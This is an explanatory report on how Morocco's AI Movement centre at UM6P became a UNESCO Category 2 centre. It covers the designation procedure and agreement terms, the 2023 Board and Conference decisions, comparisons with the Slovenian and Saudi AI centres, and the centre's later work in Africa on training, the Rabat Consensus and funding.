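# AI Movement's designation as a UNESCO Category 2 centre for artificial intelligence

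## What a UNESCO Category 2 centre is and what it must do

AI Movement, formally the International Center for Artificial Intelligence of Morocco, is part of Mohammed VI Polytechnic University (UM6P), a university backed by the state-owned phosphate group OCP. In November 2023, UNESCO designated it a Category 2 centre, with special attention to Africa. A Category 2 centre operates "under the auspices of UNESCO" but is not legally part of the organization.

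Three parts of UNESCO are involved in designating a centre. The General Conference, the assembly of all member states, meets every two years and makes the decision. The Executive Board, made up of 58 member states elected by the Conference, examines proposals beforehand and makes recommendations. The Director-General runs the secretariat, UNESCO's permanent staff, and signs the agreement with the host country once the Conference has authorized it.

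### Category 1 and Category 2

Category 1 institutes are part of UNESCO. UNESCO founds and funds them, and they follow its financial and administrative regulations, according to *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the Joint Inspection Unit, which inspects bodies across the UN system.

A May 2023 proposal for a Category 1 institute in Shanghai, devoted to science, technology, engineering and mathematics education, illustrates the control this involves. The Executive Board's decision appears in UNESCO's *القرارات التي اعتمدها المجلس التنفيذي في دورته السادسة عشرة بعد المائتين* (2023), the Arabic edition of the decisions of its 216th session. The institute would have a governing board of twelve. The General Conference would elect six members and the Director-General would appoint five, including one proposed by China. The last member, from Shanghai, would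 sit ex officio, without a vote. The Executive Board also recommended that UNESCO's own 2024–2025 budget include money for the institute.

The host country or a parent institution funds a Category 2 centre, and UNESCO's role in governing it is usually limited to a seat on the board. A Category 2 centre is different from a "UNESCO centre", a name that some non-governmental bodies in the movement of UNESCO clubs and associations used. In 2019 UNESCO was phasing out that name and told those bodies to become Category 2 centres, clubs or associations.

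The General Conference has rewritten the rules for Category 2 more than once. At its 33rd session, in 2005, it approved guidelines for both categories (33 C/Resolution 90), and the Board still assessed the Shanghai proposal against them in 2023. In 2013, the Conference approved a strategy for Category 2 alone, with a model agreement attached (37 C/Resolution 93). On 25 November 2019, it replaced both with a new strategy and a set of new model agreements (40 C/Resolution 99). It instructed the Director-General to apply the new strategy to every later proposal and renewal. The Board cited the 2019 resolution when it took up Morocco's case in October 2023.

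### From proposal to signature

A member state starts the process by proposing an institution. Under the 2013 rules, available in a later posting of UNESCO's *Integrated Comprehensive Strategy for Category 2 Institutes and Centres* (2016), the institution could already exist or still be in development.

UNESCO then carries out a feasibility study. The 2013 procedure required UNESCO to assess whether the centre would duplicate other Category 2 bodies or similar institutions elsewhere in the UN system, whether the secretariat could still coordinate the whole group with one more member, and whether the centre's finances would last. The study also had to include a draft agreement and a draft decision for the Board, so the Board could see the proposed terms when it judged the proposal. Every departure from the model agreement had to be identified and explained.

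The Board then examines the proposal. In 2019 it examined Slovenia's proposal for the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana. The Board considered a document that described the proposal and analysed its feasibility, welcomed the plan, and recommended that the General Conference approve it at its 40th session (UNESCO, 2019). That session also adopted the new strategy, so Slovenia's proposal reached the Conference under the rules that the strategy replaced.

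The order of steps stayed the same afterwards. UNESCO's *القرارات التي اعتمدها المجلس التنفيذي في دورته السابعة عشرة بعد المائتين* (2023), the Arabic edition of the Board's decisions of October 2023, contains three new proposals: an institute for biosphere reserves in Germany, AI Movement in Morocco and a centre for AI research and ethics in Saudi Arabia. The Board's finance and administration commission considered them first. The full Board then recommended that the Conference approve each one and, at the same session, authorize the Director-General to sign the agreement. For Germany and Morocco, the Board also noted differences between the draft agreement and the 2019 model. The model is thus a starting point for drafting, and a particular centre's obligations may differ from it.

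The General Conference grants the status by vote. Under the 2013 strategy, its decision had to state that the entity was "under UNESCO's auspices" and explicitly authorize the Director-General to conclude the agreement. The Conference could in certain cases let the Board decide on its behalf.

The parties sign the agreement last, sometimes months later, because they may still have to settle the text. AI Movement's signed agreement was announced in June 2024. Some agreements take effect on signature, while others require a further step to enter into force. In October 2023, for example, the Board gave a groundwater centre in Uruguay more than a year to finish its agreement and bring it into force.

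### The terms of an agreement

The agreements differ in who signs them. Germany's and Morocco's are tripartite, with UNESCO, the government and the institution all signing one text. Elsewhere UNESCO signs an agreement with the government and a separate memorandum of understanding with the centre. It chose this arrangement for a Bulgarian heritage centre and drafted such a memorandum for an Indian centre. UNESCO's *Agreement on the Establishment of the International Centre*, which covers a human rights centre in Graz, has only UNESCO and the Republic of Austria as parties. The form matters mainly for the centre, which takes on duties directly towards UNESCO only if it signs something itself.

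Ahanhanzo's *Draft Agreement* is a good example of the clauses in such an agreement. Ahanhanzo prepared it for the renewal of India's International Training Centre for Operational Oceanography. UNESCO's legal office cleared the text in January 2025, when the Director-General's cabinet had not yet approved it. It is an unsigned draft for one centre, and Morocco's terms may differ, but it covers the questions that UNESCO and any host have to settle.

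Most of the firm duties fall on the government. India must take the measures needed to keep the centre running, guarantee its autonomy, and ensure that it has the legal capacity to make contracts, bring court cases and own property. The Indian centre exercises that capacity through its parent, the Indian National Centre for Ocean Information Services, so a Category 2 centre need not be a separate legal person. The government provides all the money or resources in kind that the centre needs, along with administrative staff and permanent premises. This duty is subject to Indian law and the annual budget, so the centre could shrink in a lean year without India being in breach.

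UNESCO promises much less. It *may* send experts, exchange staff temporarily (with each side still paying its own people) or, exceptionally, second someone to a joint project. This help must fit within UNESCO's approved programme and budget, and the draft includes no regular UNESCO grant to the centre. UNESCO also accepts no legal responsibility for what the centre does or fails to do, and no financial liability beyond what the agreement expressly states. If UNESCO and India disagree about what the agreement means, they settle it by mutual understanding, without an arbitrator.

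UNESCO influences the centre through the governing board. The Director-General has a representative on the board, as do the government and any other member states that have notified the centre that they wish to take part. The board meets at least once a year, and the Director-General can call an extraordinary session. It approves the centre's longer-term programmes, annual work plan, budget and staffing table. One reviewer of the draft asked in the margin whether the parent institute would also have a seat, which the text had left open.

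The centre's director must report to this board each year on what the centre has contributed to UNESCO's programme, global strategies and priorities. A busy, well-run centre could therefore still have a weak report if little of its work served UNESCO's programme. The board also examines periodic independent audits of the centre's accounts.

In return, the centre may add "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its title and put the UNESCO logo on its letterhead, documents and website, under conditions set by UNESCO's governing bodies. It may not use the name or logo without a valid agreement. This permission is a large part of the status's value to a centre that receives no regular money from UNESCO.

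### Renewal and lapse

The Indian draft agreement runs for eight years. UNESCO may evaluate the centre at any time, at the expense of the centre or the government, and must do so before a renewal. UNESCO manages the renewal evaluation, which assesses the centre's contribution to UNESCO's programme, and the centre pays for all of it. Either party may then withdraw or ask to revise the agreement. A party can withdraw without giving a reason, and the withdrawal takes effect within 30 days of the other party receiving notice. The agreement with the government also ends on the day the memorandum with the centre's parent institute ends.

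The Executive Board decides on renewal after the Director-General makes a recommendation. The 2013 strategy already required a formal review before any renewal decision. The process can run late. Of the seven existing centres whose cases came before the Board in October 2023, only one obtained a full renewal.

| Centre | Host | Outcome in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher development, South Asia | Sri Lanka | Further extension to 31 December 2025 |
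| Groundwater management, Latin America and the Caribbean | Uruguay | Extension to 31 December 2024 |
| Ecohydrology, Africa | Ethiopia | Extension to 31 December 2025 |
| Intangible heritage, Africa | Algeria | Extension to 31 December 2024 |
| World Heritage, Arab states | Bahrain | Extension to 31 December 2024 |
| Intangible heritage, Latin America | Peru | Extension to 31 December 2024, on condition that the General Conference approved a retroactive grant |
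| Intangible heritage, South-Eastern Europe | Bulgaria | Renewal for eight years |

The renewal of Bulgaria's centre in Sofia followed the intended procedure. After an evaluation, the Board noted that the centre was performing its role satisfactorily and renewed its status, as the Director-General had recommended. The Board also invited the government and the centre to carry out the evaluation's recommendations. New centres need the approval of the General Conference, which represents all member states, but the Board can renew a centre without a Conference vote.

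The Board granted most of the extensions to allow time for unfinished paperwork. Ethiopia's centre still lacked both a completed evaluation and a draft agreement, and the Board was waiting for the evaluation results for Algeria's and Bahrain's centres. The Board did not find in any of these decisions that a centre had failed.

Peru's centre, in Cusco, came closest to losing its status. The government had not finished negotiating the new agreement, and the Board urged it to do so by the end of 2024. The Board also recommended that the General Conference make an exception to the 2019 strategy and grant the status retroactively from 21 October 2023. The Board's session closed on 18 October and the Conference did not meet until November, so the dates imply a gap of some weeks with no status in force. If the Conference had refused, the Board's extension would have lapsed too. Under wording like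 that of the Indian draft, a centre in that position would also lose the right to use UNESCO's name and logo, whatever the quality of its work.

### What inspectors have found

These evaluations cover individual centres, and there is much less evidence on how well Category 2 centres serve UNESCO as a group. In the 2019 resolution, the General Conference called them important partners that could contribute significantly to UNESCO's programmes and priorities. In a review based on information up to August 2025, Goitsemang found that UNESCO managed its relations with Category 2 institutes, civil society networks and other UN bodies "in silos", even though their work overlaps. Goitsemang did not quantify the centres' contributions or how many report as required. The inspection team surveyed the Category 1 institutes but not the Category 2 centres, so the finding about silos is a judgement about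 UNESCO's management and provides little evidence of the centres' performance.

The same review also made a broader and probably more important finding, that UNESCO has no method for measuring the effect of partnerships that bring it something other than money, such as training, policy advice or the exchange of knowledge. Goitsemang did not name Category 2 centres here, but most of their work fits this description. UNESCO also has few staff who might follow such partnerships. Its central partnerships division had 31 people, and roughly 80 percent of them concentrated on administrative tasks such as memorandums and compliance.

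Evaluations may also go unpublished. The Indian draft requires UNESCO to publish the conclusions of any evaluation on the responsible programme sector's website. But Goitsemang found that evaluations that sectors and field offices commission themselves stay on UNESCO's internal network because the organization lacks the capacity to publish them. If renewal evaluations are among these, outsiders will often see the Board's decision on a centre but not the evidence for it.

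According to Goitsemang, even the Category 1 institutes, which UNESCO owns, tended to answer more to their own boards than to UNESCO's senior management. UNESCO has less control over a Category 2 centre, and much of its influence depends on how actively its representative uses the seat on the board. Goitsemang suggested a formal method for assessing non-financial partnerships, with performance indicators in UNESCO's regular reporting. UNESCO's partnership strategy for 2026–2029 already provides for better tracking of non-financial contributions, and at the time of the review its staff were developing indicators for partnerships in advocacy.

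## How the Moroccan centre was proposed and approved, 2018 to 2023

UNESCO and UM6P were working together on AI before AI Movement existed. In December 2018 UNESCO held an international forum on AI, supported by Microsoft, at the university's campus in Benguerir. More than 200 people took part, according to Africanews' *UNESCO aims to strengthen deep learning in Africa* (2018). Morocco World News reported beforehand that the programme would cover AI as a tool for development, its future in Africa and the ethical issues it raises there. The guest list included Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, the president of the General Conference and Morocco's education minister.

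The forum ended with the Benguerir Declaration. Morocco's Higher Council for Education, Training and Scientific Research (CSEFRS) later credited it with laying the basis for a pan-African AI strategy. The council's programme for a symposium in Rabat, *L’intelligence artificielle levier de transformation de l’éducation* (2023), linked the forum to UNESCO's 2022–2029 strategy for Africa. It said that UNESCO was coordinating projects with UM6P and AI Movement under the strategy's fourth flagship programme, to apply new technologies to sustainable development in Africa and to build skills there.

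AI Movement's executive president, Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, was a member of the council and gave an opening lecture at the symposium. The council's account is reasonable evidence that UNESCO and the centre were cooperating by late 2023, but it does not show that anyone at the 2018 forum planned a UNESCO centre.

### Who founded AI Movement, and when

The best-supported account is that UM6P created the centre in March 2021, the date given in morocco24's *High-Level Forum on Artificial Intelligence as Lever for Development in Africa*. In November 2023, El Fallah Seghrouchni said the centre had existed for two and a half years, which also points to spring 2021. El Fallah Seghrouchni also writes in *The Executive President’s Message* that it was created within UM6P.

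Two other sources give later dates. Digital Africa puts the launch at the end of 2022, probably because the centre's building opened that November. UM6P's *AI Mouvement Restructures Its Governance to Strengthen Ethical and Sustainable AI* gives 2022 as the year of creation and describes the centre as an association affiliated to the university. If the centre already had this form in 2023, that would help explain why it could be a party to its own agreement with UNESCO and the government.

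Barlaman Today's *Morocco seeks to lead in AI* (2024), a summary of an article in the French newspaper *Le Monde*, gives a different account of the founding. It names OCP and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as co-founders in 2021. OCP's role makes sense, since it backs the university and was giving the centre about €1 million a year. MIT's role is doubtful, because neither UM6P nor El Fallah Seghrouchni mentions MIT in the accounts of the founding cited here, and the summary later presents MIT only as a model for the centre, with vastly greater resources.

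El Fallah Seghrouchni, the centre's head, is a computer scientist who was also a professor at Sorbonne University in Paris. According to CSEFRS, she belonged to UNESCO's world commission on the ethics of science and technology and to a UNESCO expert group on AI and the future of learning. She therefore had her own ties to UNESCO before Morocco's proposal reached the Executive Board.

### From partnership to proposal

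In July 2022 the centre signed a partnership agreement with UNESCO for the "co-implementation of capacity building projects in AI in Africa", as quoted in *UM6P's AI movement to Host Inauguration of Artificial Intelligence Dome* (Zouiten, 2022). Capacity building here means training people and strengthening institutions. The centre was therefore already cooperating with UNESCO under a formal agreement for work in Africa some sixteen months before it obtained Category 2 status, which gave the relationship a higher rank and added obligations.

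The centre opened its building, the "AI Dome", at the Technopolis site in Rabat on 9 November 2022. A three-day conference on ethical and responsible AI in Africa accompanied the opening. The centre also awarded prizes for a hackathon on AI for women's empowerment that it had organized with UN Women Morocco. ActuIA (2022) reported that El Fallah Seghrouchni wanted the building to become a national and continental hub for partnerships and research. In its statement for the occasion, UM6P called itself one of Africa's pioneers in discussions with UNESCO about AI and development.

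Four months later the centre presented itself at UNESCO's headquarters. On 13 March 2023 Morocco's permanent delegation held an afternoon conference there on AI and sustainable development in Africa. Its partners were AI Movement and the UNESCO sector responsible for Priority Africa and external relations. Three of UNESCO's assistant directors-general attended:

- Firmin Matoko, for Priority Africa and external relations
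- Tawfik Jelassi, for communication and information
- Gabriela Ramos, for social and human sciences

Representatives of member states also attended. The first panel dealt with the centre as a hub for research and innovation. The second covered the UN's Sustainable Development Goals and the third covered regional partnerships, with the mayor of Bouaké in Côte d'Ivoire among the speakers. AI Movement's *Moroccan delegation at UNESCO hosts conference on AI* describes the event as a chance to present the centre's mission and its "natural and strategic collaboration with UNESCO". It does not mention a Category 2 application, but the conference introduced the centre to senior UNESCO staff and national delegates seven months before the Board took up Morocco's proposal.

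In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an undated set of slides, El Fallah Seghrouchni described the centre's mission and its contribution to the strategic objectives of UNESCO's communication and information programmes. UNESCO judges Category 2 centres on this kind of contribution. Her examples included a system that estimates the distribution of wealth from a satellite image and a project on breast cancer screening. The slides give no results for these projects.

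### The Executive Board's decision

The Board met from 4 to 18 October 2023 and considered Morocco's case in document 217 EX/13.II. Its decision has eight paragraphs. In the Arabic edition of the decisions that UNESCO published, they run as follows:

1. The Board recalls 40 C/Resolution 99, the 2019 rules for Category 2.
2. It states that it has examined document 217 EX/13.II.
3. It stresses the importance of international and regional cooperation in developing human and institutional capacities in AI.
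4. It recalls that member states have committed themselves to pursuing, through international cooperation, the goals of the UN's 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development and the African Union's Agenda 2063.
5. It recognizes the important opportunities that the status could open for action and international cooperation within UNESCO's programmes.
6. It welcomes Morocco's proposal to make AI Movement a Category 2 centre, with special attention to Africa.
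7. It notes the differences between the model tripartite agreement and the draft for Morocco.
8. It recommends that the General Conference approve the status at its 42nd session and authorize the Director-General, at the same session, to sign the agreement.

The decision refers to the centre's African remit only in the sixth paragraph, where the Board welcomes the proposal. The Board did not list countries, set a share of the budget or activities for work outside Morocco, or ask for results by a certain date. The recommendation in the last paragraph has no regional wording. The reference to Africa is best read as a statement of emphasis, and any firmer duty towards other African countries would have to come from the agreement.

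The centre's promise to work on AI in Africa fitted a priority that UNESCO's members had already accepted. At the same session, in its decision on the 2024–2025 programme and budget, the Board welcomed a stronger focus on the organization's two global priorities, Africa and gender equality.

The mention of Agenda 2063 is limited evidence of an African mandate, because the Board used the same paragraph, with both agendas, in its decision on the Saudi centre, which has no special African remit. The paragraph on opportunities appears in the Moroccan decision but not in the Saudi or German ones. It is the closest the Board came to giving its own reason for this particular centre, and it refers to what the status might make possible without judging what the centre had already done.

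The Board also did not state in its decision whether AI Movement had enough staff and money. In the German case, it expressly noted the main findings of the feasibility study, but it included no such paragraph for Morocco or Saudi Arabia. This may only be a difference in drafting, and it does not mean that UNESCO skipped the assessment. Still, nobody can cite the Moroccan decision as a finding by the Board that the centre was financially sound or scientifically excellent.

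According to Barlaman Today's account of the *Le Monde* article, El Fallah Seghrouchni was supervising seven teacher-researchers and eighteen doctoral students in March 2024, and the centre's budget had reached €3.5 million in 2023, thanks to research contracts with companies and income from training courses. If OCP's contribution remained at about €1 million, the centre was earning roughly 70 percent of its budget. That would have made it less dependent on OCP, but contract income can fall from year to year, and company contracts need not serve UNESCO's programme. A group of this size could run training courses and a handful of research projects, but it would need partners to serve all of Africa.

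### Approval by the General Conference

The General Conference met in Paris from 7 to 22 November 2023, with 194 member states represented, according to *42nd Session of the General Conference of UNESCO* (2023), by the Permanent Delegation of Japan to UNESCO. It approved AI Movement's designation on 14 November. UM6P announced the decision the next day in a press release, *Le Centre international d’intelligence artificielle du Maroc « Ai Movement »* (2023). The three parties had not yet signed their agreement, but the university said they would do so in the near future.

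UM6P presented the vote as recognition of Morocco's regional leadership in new technologies and its policy of solidarity with Africa, and said the Board and the Conference had widely applauded the designation. El Fallah Seghrouchni said the centre was joining a worldwide network of institutions "sélectionnées pour leur excellence" (selected for their excellence). The Board used more reserved language. It "welcomed" the proposal, the verb it also used for the German and Saudi centres, and did not mention leadership or excellence.

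El Fallah Seghrouchni spoke mainly about practical benefits when she talked to the Moroccan state news agency. *Morocco's Ai Movement-UM6P Receives UNESCO Category II Status in Paris* (Zouiten, 2023) reported her hopes that the label would make the centre more visible, connect it with other centres of excellence, and attract investment and talented staff. These were still predictions in November 2023. Morocco's delegation to UNESCO also expected more regional and multilateral cooperation.

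She also said the designation reflected the centre's commitment to responsible and ethical AI, especially in Africa. The emphasis on ethics came from the centre. The Board had written about building AI capacity in general, and its decision on Morocco does not contain the word "ethics".

### The centres in Slovenia and Saudi Arabia

UNESCO already had a Category 2 centre for AI, the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI) in Ljubljana, which the General Conference had approved in 2019. At its 2023 session, the General Conference also approved the International Center for AI Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh. The table compares the Board's decisions on the Moroccan and Saudi centres with the draft resolution on the Slovenian one.

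| | IRCAI (Slovenia) | AI Movement (Morocco) | ICAIRE (Saudi Arabia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Draft resolution, 2019 | Board decision, 2023 | Board decision, 2023 |
| Capacity building | Not mentioned | In AI | In the ethics of AI |
| Regional wording | None | Special attention to Africa | Focus on the Arab states |
| UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics | Did not yet exist | Not cited | Cited |
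| Agenda 2063 | Not cited | Cited | Cited |
| Departures from the model agreement | None mentioned | Noted | None mentioned |

The three centres were at different stages. IRCAI was a new centre at an established research body, the Jožef Stefan Institute, and a UNESCO technical mission assessed the plan in January 2019, as UNESCO (2019) told the General Conference. ICAIRE was newer still. The Saudi cabinet approved its establishment on 25 July 2023, with legal personality and financial and administrative independence, according to Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh's ICAIRE granted UNESCO Category 2 status* (2023). About a week later the government was seeking Category 2 status for it, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Seeks to Include AI Center under UNESCO* reported, and the Conference granted it in November. By then AI Movement had a building, researchers and a partnership with UNESCO. Since all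 three centres obtained the same status, the status alone is poor evidence of a centre's record.

UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. The Moroccan decision, unlike the Saudi one, does not mention it, probably because the Saudi centre has ethics in its name and mandate, not because Morocco opposed the Recommendation. The North Africa Post's *Ethics and AI* reported that the education minister, Chakib Benmoussa, had announced its official implementation in Morocco, making the country one of the first to implement it. In a separate decision in October 2023, the Board invited all member states to support the Recommendation by funding research and capacity building. AI Movement could work on AI ethics even though its own decision did not mention the Recommendation.

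UM6P's press release and Zouiten's news report both called AI Movement the first Category 2 centre for AI in Africa. This is correct, since the only earlier one was in Slovenia and the other centre approved in 2023 is in Riyadh. SecurityInformed's report on a Saudi summit in September 2024 still named only these three when it described a joint session of UNESCO's Category 2 centres. Africa already had Category 2 centres in other fields, including the ecohydrology centre in Ethiopia and the heritage centre in Algeria. The claim also does not mean that AI Movement was the first AI research centre on the continent.

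Although the Moroccan centre came first, the Board's decision does not reserve AI in Africa for Morocco or prevent UNESCO from designating another African centre. IRCAI's strategies include cooperation between North and South "with special emphasis on supporting the development of a vibrant AI ecosystem in Africa". IRCAI's draft resolution had no regional wording, so a Category 2 centre can evidently focus on Africa even if the UNESCO text does not mention the continent.

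ICAIRE's region also overlaps with the Moroccan centre's. Saudi Gazette and Arab News' *UNESCO grants Saudi AI center Category 2 status* (2023) both describe its focus as the Middle East, but the Board referred to the Arab states without limiting them to the Middle East. Egypt, Algeria, Tunisia and Morocco are both Arab and African. A North African government that wants help with AI policy could therefore turn to the centre in Rabat or the one in Riyadh, and the Ljubljana centre's strategy allows it to offer help as well.

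## The 2024 agreement and the centre's work in Africa since

The General Conference's vote in November 2023 gave AI Movement its status, but UNESCO, the Government of Morocco and the centre still had to sign their agreement. UNESCO (2024) announced the signing on 4 July 2024 and called it a milestone "two years in the making". In July 2022, UNESCO and the centre had signed their partnership for training in Africa, so work on the status may have begun around then, more than a year before the Executive Board considered Morocco's proposal.

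### The tripartite agreement

The parties probably signed the agreement during the High-Level Forum on Artificial Intelligence, which UM6P and UNESCO held at the university's site in the Rabat area from 3 to 5 June 2024. When the forum opened, Morocco's state news agency, MAP, reported that it would include the official launch of the Category 2 centre. Media Rights Agenda's *Africa Adopts Consensus on Artificial Intelligence for the Continent* later described the signing as part of the forum's conclusion. But UNESCO (2024), in its fuller account of the forum on 20 June, described the closing ceremony without mentioning a signing. In July, UNESCO gave neither the signing date nor the signatories' names.

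The signed agreement does not appear to be public, and little is certain about its terms. The centre is a party to it, so it has duties directly towards UNESCO. In November 2023, before the signing, UM6P wrote that host states finance Category 2 centres directly, but this was a general description and does not show what Morocco agreed to pay.

It is also unclear how the agreement differs from the model agreement. The Board noted in October 2023 that Morocco's draft differed from the model, but it did not list the differences in its decision. The parties then had about eight months to change the draft further.

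UNESCO has not said how long the agreement lasts, or whether it took effect on signature or required ratification by Morocco. It has treated the centre as a full Category 2 centre since the summer of 2024, which suggests that the agreement is in force. Without the agreement's text, outsiders cannot tell when the first renewal is due or whether the centre must do a certain amount of work outside Morocco, a question the Board's decision left open.

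### The Rabat forum and the African Consensus

The forum was the centre's first large event for the continent after the designation. According to Ai Movement, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos visited the centre on 17 May, just over two weeks before the forum opened, to discuss its projects and the ethics of AI.

Reports differ on how many countries were represented at the forum. MAP reported more than 30, including about 15 from Africa, and China Daily (2024) gave similar figures from a Xinhua news agency report. UNESCO later reported delegations from over 20 countries. By MAP's count, a little over a quarter of the African Union's 55 member states were represented.

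Barlaman Today reported in March 2024 that El Fallah Seghrouchni hoped ministers and African Union representatives would attend. The dignitaries UNESCO later named were three Moroccan ministers, an adviser to the king and UNESCO's own Tawfik Jelassi. UNESCO also mentioned unnamed diplomats and political figures, so ministers from other African countries may have taken part. Morocco's ambassador to the UN, Omar Hilale, told the opening session that the centre was open to all of Africa and did not focus only on a Moroccan vision, MAP reported.

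The panels covered a continental AI strategy and the roles of parliaments and courts in governing AI. UNESCO's Africa sector also ran a workshop for around twenty participants on the future of AI in Africa by 2050.

At the closing ceremony El Fallah Seghrouchni presented the African Consensus on Artificial Intelligence, also known as the Rabat Consensus, and the participants approved it by acclamation. It has three principles:

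- to build a common framework for governing AI that is global and inclusive
- to use AI in the public sector and for the common good of Africans
- to base the development and use of AI on ethics and human rights

The recommendations from the discussions were more practical. Participants wanted African countries to prioritise infrastructure, stop losing skilled people to other continents, and create and expand datasets in African languages. They also called for digital literacy for everyone, training for key groups and more international partnerships. UNESCO's summary gives no budget or deadline for any of these measures. The participants included judges, members of parliament, officials, businesspeople, activists and artists, so the text they approved by acclamation does not bind any government.

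The Global Center on AI Governance's *Emerging African Dialogues on AI and Development* compares the Consensus with a statement from a UNESCO forum for Eastern Africa, held in Nairobi later the same month. The Rabat text stresses collective frameworks and a stronger African voice in global discussions. The Nairobi statement gives more detailed recommendations on funding, skills, research and AI's energy use. The Global Center is an outside organization based in South Africa, but its chief executive, Rachel Adams, attended the Rabat forum.

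The Consensus soon received diplomatic support. The Group of Friends on Artificial Intelligence for Sustainable Development, a group of UN member states, met in New York on 22 July 2024, according to Yabiladi's *AI's role in Africa's sustainable development discussed in Morocco-US conference*. MAP reported that member states from all the UN's regional groups welcomed the Consensus there, though this did not commit them to anything. Morocco co-chairs the group with the United States, and El Fallah Seghrouchni said one aim of the meeting was to make the Consensus better known.

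The African Union's Executive Council adopted the union's own AI strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024, six weeks after the Rabat forum, according to the African Union's *Continental AI Strategy* (2024). UNESCO gave technical support for the strategy and Adams contributed to it, so the two texts involved some of the same people and institutions. But the strategy was adopted too soon after the forum for the Consensus to have shaped much of it. When the union's Peace and Security Council took up AI in April 2026, it began by recalling its own decisions from 2024 and 2025, according to the council's *Communiqué* (2026).

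There is no clear sign that the African Union or any African government has adopted a measure because of the Consensus. The most concrete follow-up has come from the forum's organizers, UNESCO and UM6P, which made the Consensus part of a joint programme with the OCP Foundation in 2025.

### Training 5,000 civil servants

UNESCO announced its largest goal for the centre alongside the agreement. UNESCO and AI Movement would train 5,000 African civil servants in AI and digital transformation over three years, or by about mid-2027. As of late 2026, neither appears to have published how many had been trained, which countries they came from or how much the training cost.

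The goal requires training nearly 1,700 civil servants a year on average. In March 2024 the centre had seven teacher-researchers, so each would have had to train about 240 a year in addition to other work. That is feasible with online courses or outside trainers, but hardly feasible with classroom teaching in Rabat.

UNESCO has since set larger targets for the same kind of training. At a 2025 conference in Cape Town, held under South Africa's G20 presidency, it promised to train at least 15,000 African civil servants, the news site CoinGeek reported. In November 2025 it was due to open a free online course for officials worldwide, made with the University of Oxford's Saïd Business School, according to *Equpping policymakers for the AI-Era* from the UK National Commission for UNESCO. The Kenya School of Government is using the course with UNESCO, and the two aim to reach 20,000 public officials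 by 2027, according to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN fund for development programmes.

UNESCO has not made clear whether people on these courses count towards the 5,000. If they do, UNESCO could reach the number with little teaching by AI Movement, and the total would be a poor measure of the centre's work. The Kenyan programme shows that UNESCO can organize such training through a national school of government, so the training does not depend on Category 2 status.

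### African women in AI

The results are much clearer for "African Women in Tech and AI", a three-year UNESCO and AI Movement project funded by the OCP Foundation, the phosphate group's charitable arm. The project aimed to train 150 women entrepreneurs from all five regions of Africa. According to UNESCO (2024), it had trained 114 by August 2024, and the remaining 36 were to follow in 2025.

The 2024 group had 80 women from 28 countries, about half the countries in Africa. They took a three-month online course and then spent two weeks at the centre in Rabat. The course covered programming, data science, machine learning, leadership, the ethics of AI, and project management and market research for African conditions.

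A jury from UNESCO, the centre and the foundation chose 15 women for further funding and support. More than half of their start-ups dealt with health, education or agriculture. In August 2024 the centre was hosting eight of the start-ups in its incubator. UNESCO did not publish the project's budget or the size of the grants.

These figures show that the centre has taught people from well beyond Morocco, but not how the businesses fared afterwards. Barlaman Today's summary of the article in *Le Monde* mentions a woman from Benin who designed a water filter and another from Tanzania whose application detects diseases in chickens from their droppings. El Fallah Seghrouchni said the question was now how to sell such innovations, and she saw the lack of funding as the weak point of AI in Africa. There appear to be no later public figures on sales, jobs or surviving companies. It is also unclear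 whether the last 36 women completed their training in 2025.

The project began before the tripartite agreement. GCED Clearinghouse's *Ai movement, launches its second Summer Camp* reported that the women who came to Rabat in July 2024 were the project's second cohort. The 114 women trained by that August included 34 trained before that cohort. With a third group due in 2025, the three-year project probably started in 2023, before or around the time of the General Conference's vote. UNESCO and the centre already had a partnership for this work, and the OCP Foundation funded it, so the project probably did not require Category 2 status.

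### The $6 million programme of 2025

In 2025 UNESCO, UM6P and the OCP Foundation agreed on a programme for Africa and committed $6 million to it for 2025 to 2027. Mostapha Terrab, chairman of OCP Group, and Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, signed the agreement in Paris. The three institutions had worked together since 2017, according to Assahifa's *UM6P, UNESCO & OCP Launch $6M Initiative for Africa-Focused Development*, well before AI Movement existed.

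AI is one of five parts of the programme, alongside academic exchange between African universities, the teaching of UNESCO's *General History of Africa*, the management of cultural heritage, and the restoration of ecosystems. Each part has its own agreement and timetable.

The AI part is meant to put the Rabat Consensus into practice. 7news' *UNESCO, UM6P & OCP launch $6M initiative to power Africa’s knowledge-led future* lists specialized training modules, applied research and trials of AI in public services. The wider aim is for African states to develop their own standards and institutions for AI. The modules could also serve the civil servants UNESCO and the centre promised to train, though the partners have not said so.

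The partners have not published how they will divide the $6 million. Equal shares would give AI $1.2 million over three years, or $400,000 a year, roughly a tenth of AI Movement's 2023 budget. The real share may be quite different, and some of it may go to other parts of the university. In its announcement, UM6P named the university and UNESCO as joint implementers and did not mention AI Movement. The centre is still the obvious place for the AI work, since it organized the forum that produced the Consensus.

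No results for the programme's AI part appear to be public yet, such as the number of people trained or the countries with trials in public services. The programme has another year to run. Its AI part builds directly on the 2024 forum, but UM6P and UNESCO could have organized that forum without Category 2 status, as they did the 2018 forum in Benguerir.

### Money and staff

The latest detailed figures on the centre's resources are those *Le Monde* reported in March 2024. According to Barlaman Today's summary, the 2023 budget of €3.5 million was larger than that of either the Slovenian or the Saudi Category 2 centre for AI. The comparison with the Saudi centre means little, because that centre was new in 2023.

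Direct criticism of the centre is hard to find, and most accounts of its work come from its partners or from Moroccan media. The most pointed comparison in the *Le Monde* article is with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had invested over a billion dollars in its school for AI. A centre with a few million euros a year cannot match MIT in research. It has put much of its effort into training, small grants and applications for local needs, which are more realistic goals. One of its main projects was a mobile application that scans documents in French or English and reads them aloud in Darija, Moroccan Arabic. A doctoral student at the centre said it could help rural women who cannot read to understand a prescription without showing it to someone else.

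In November 2023 El Fallah Seghrouchni hoped that the status would attract investment and talented staff. In an undated announcement, made after she left the executive presidency, UM6P said the centre had over 30 AI specialists. *Le Monde* had counted 25 researchers and doctoral students. The centre may have grown, but the two figures are hard to compare because the university did not explain whom it counts as a specialist.

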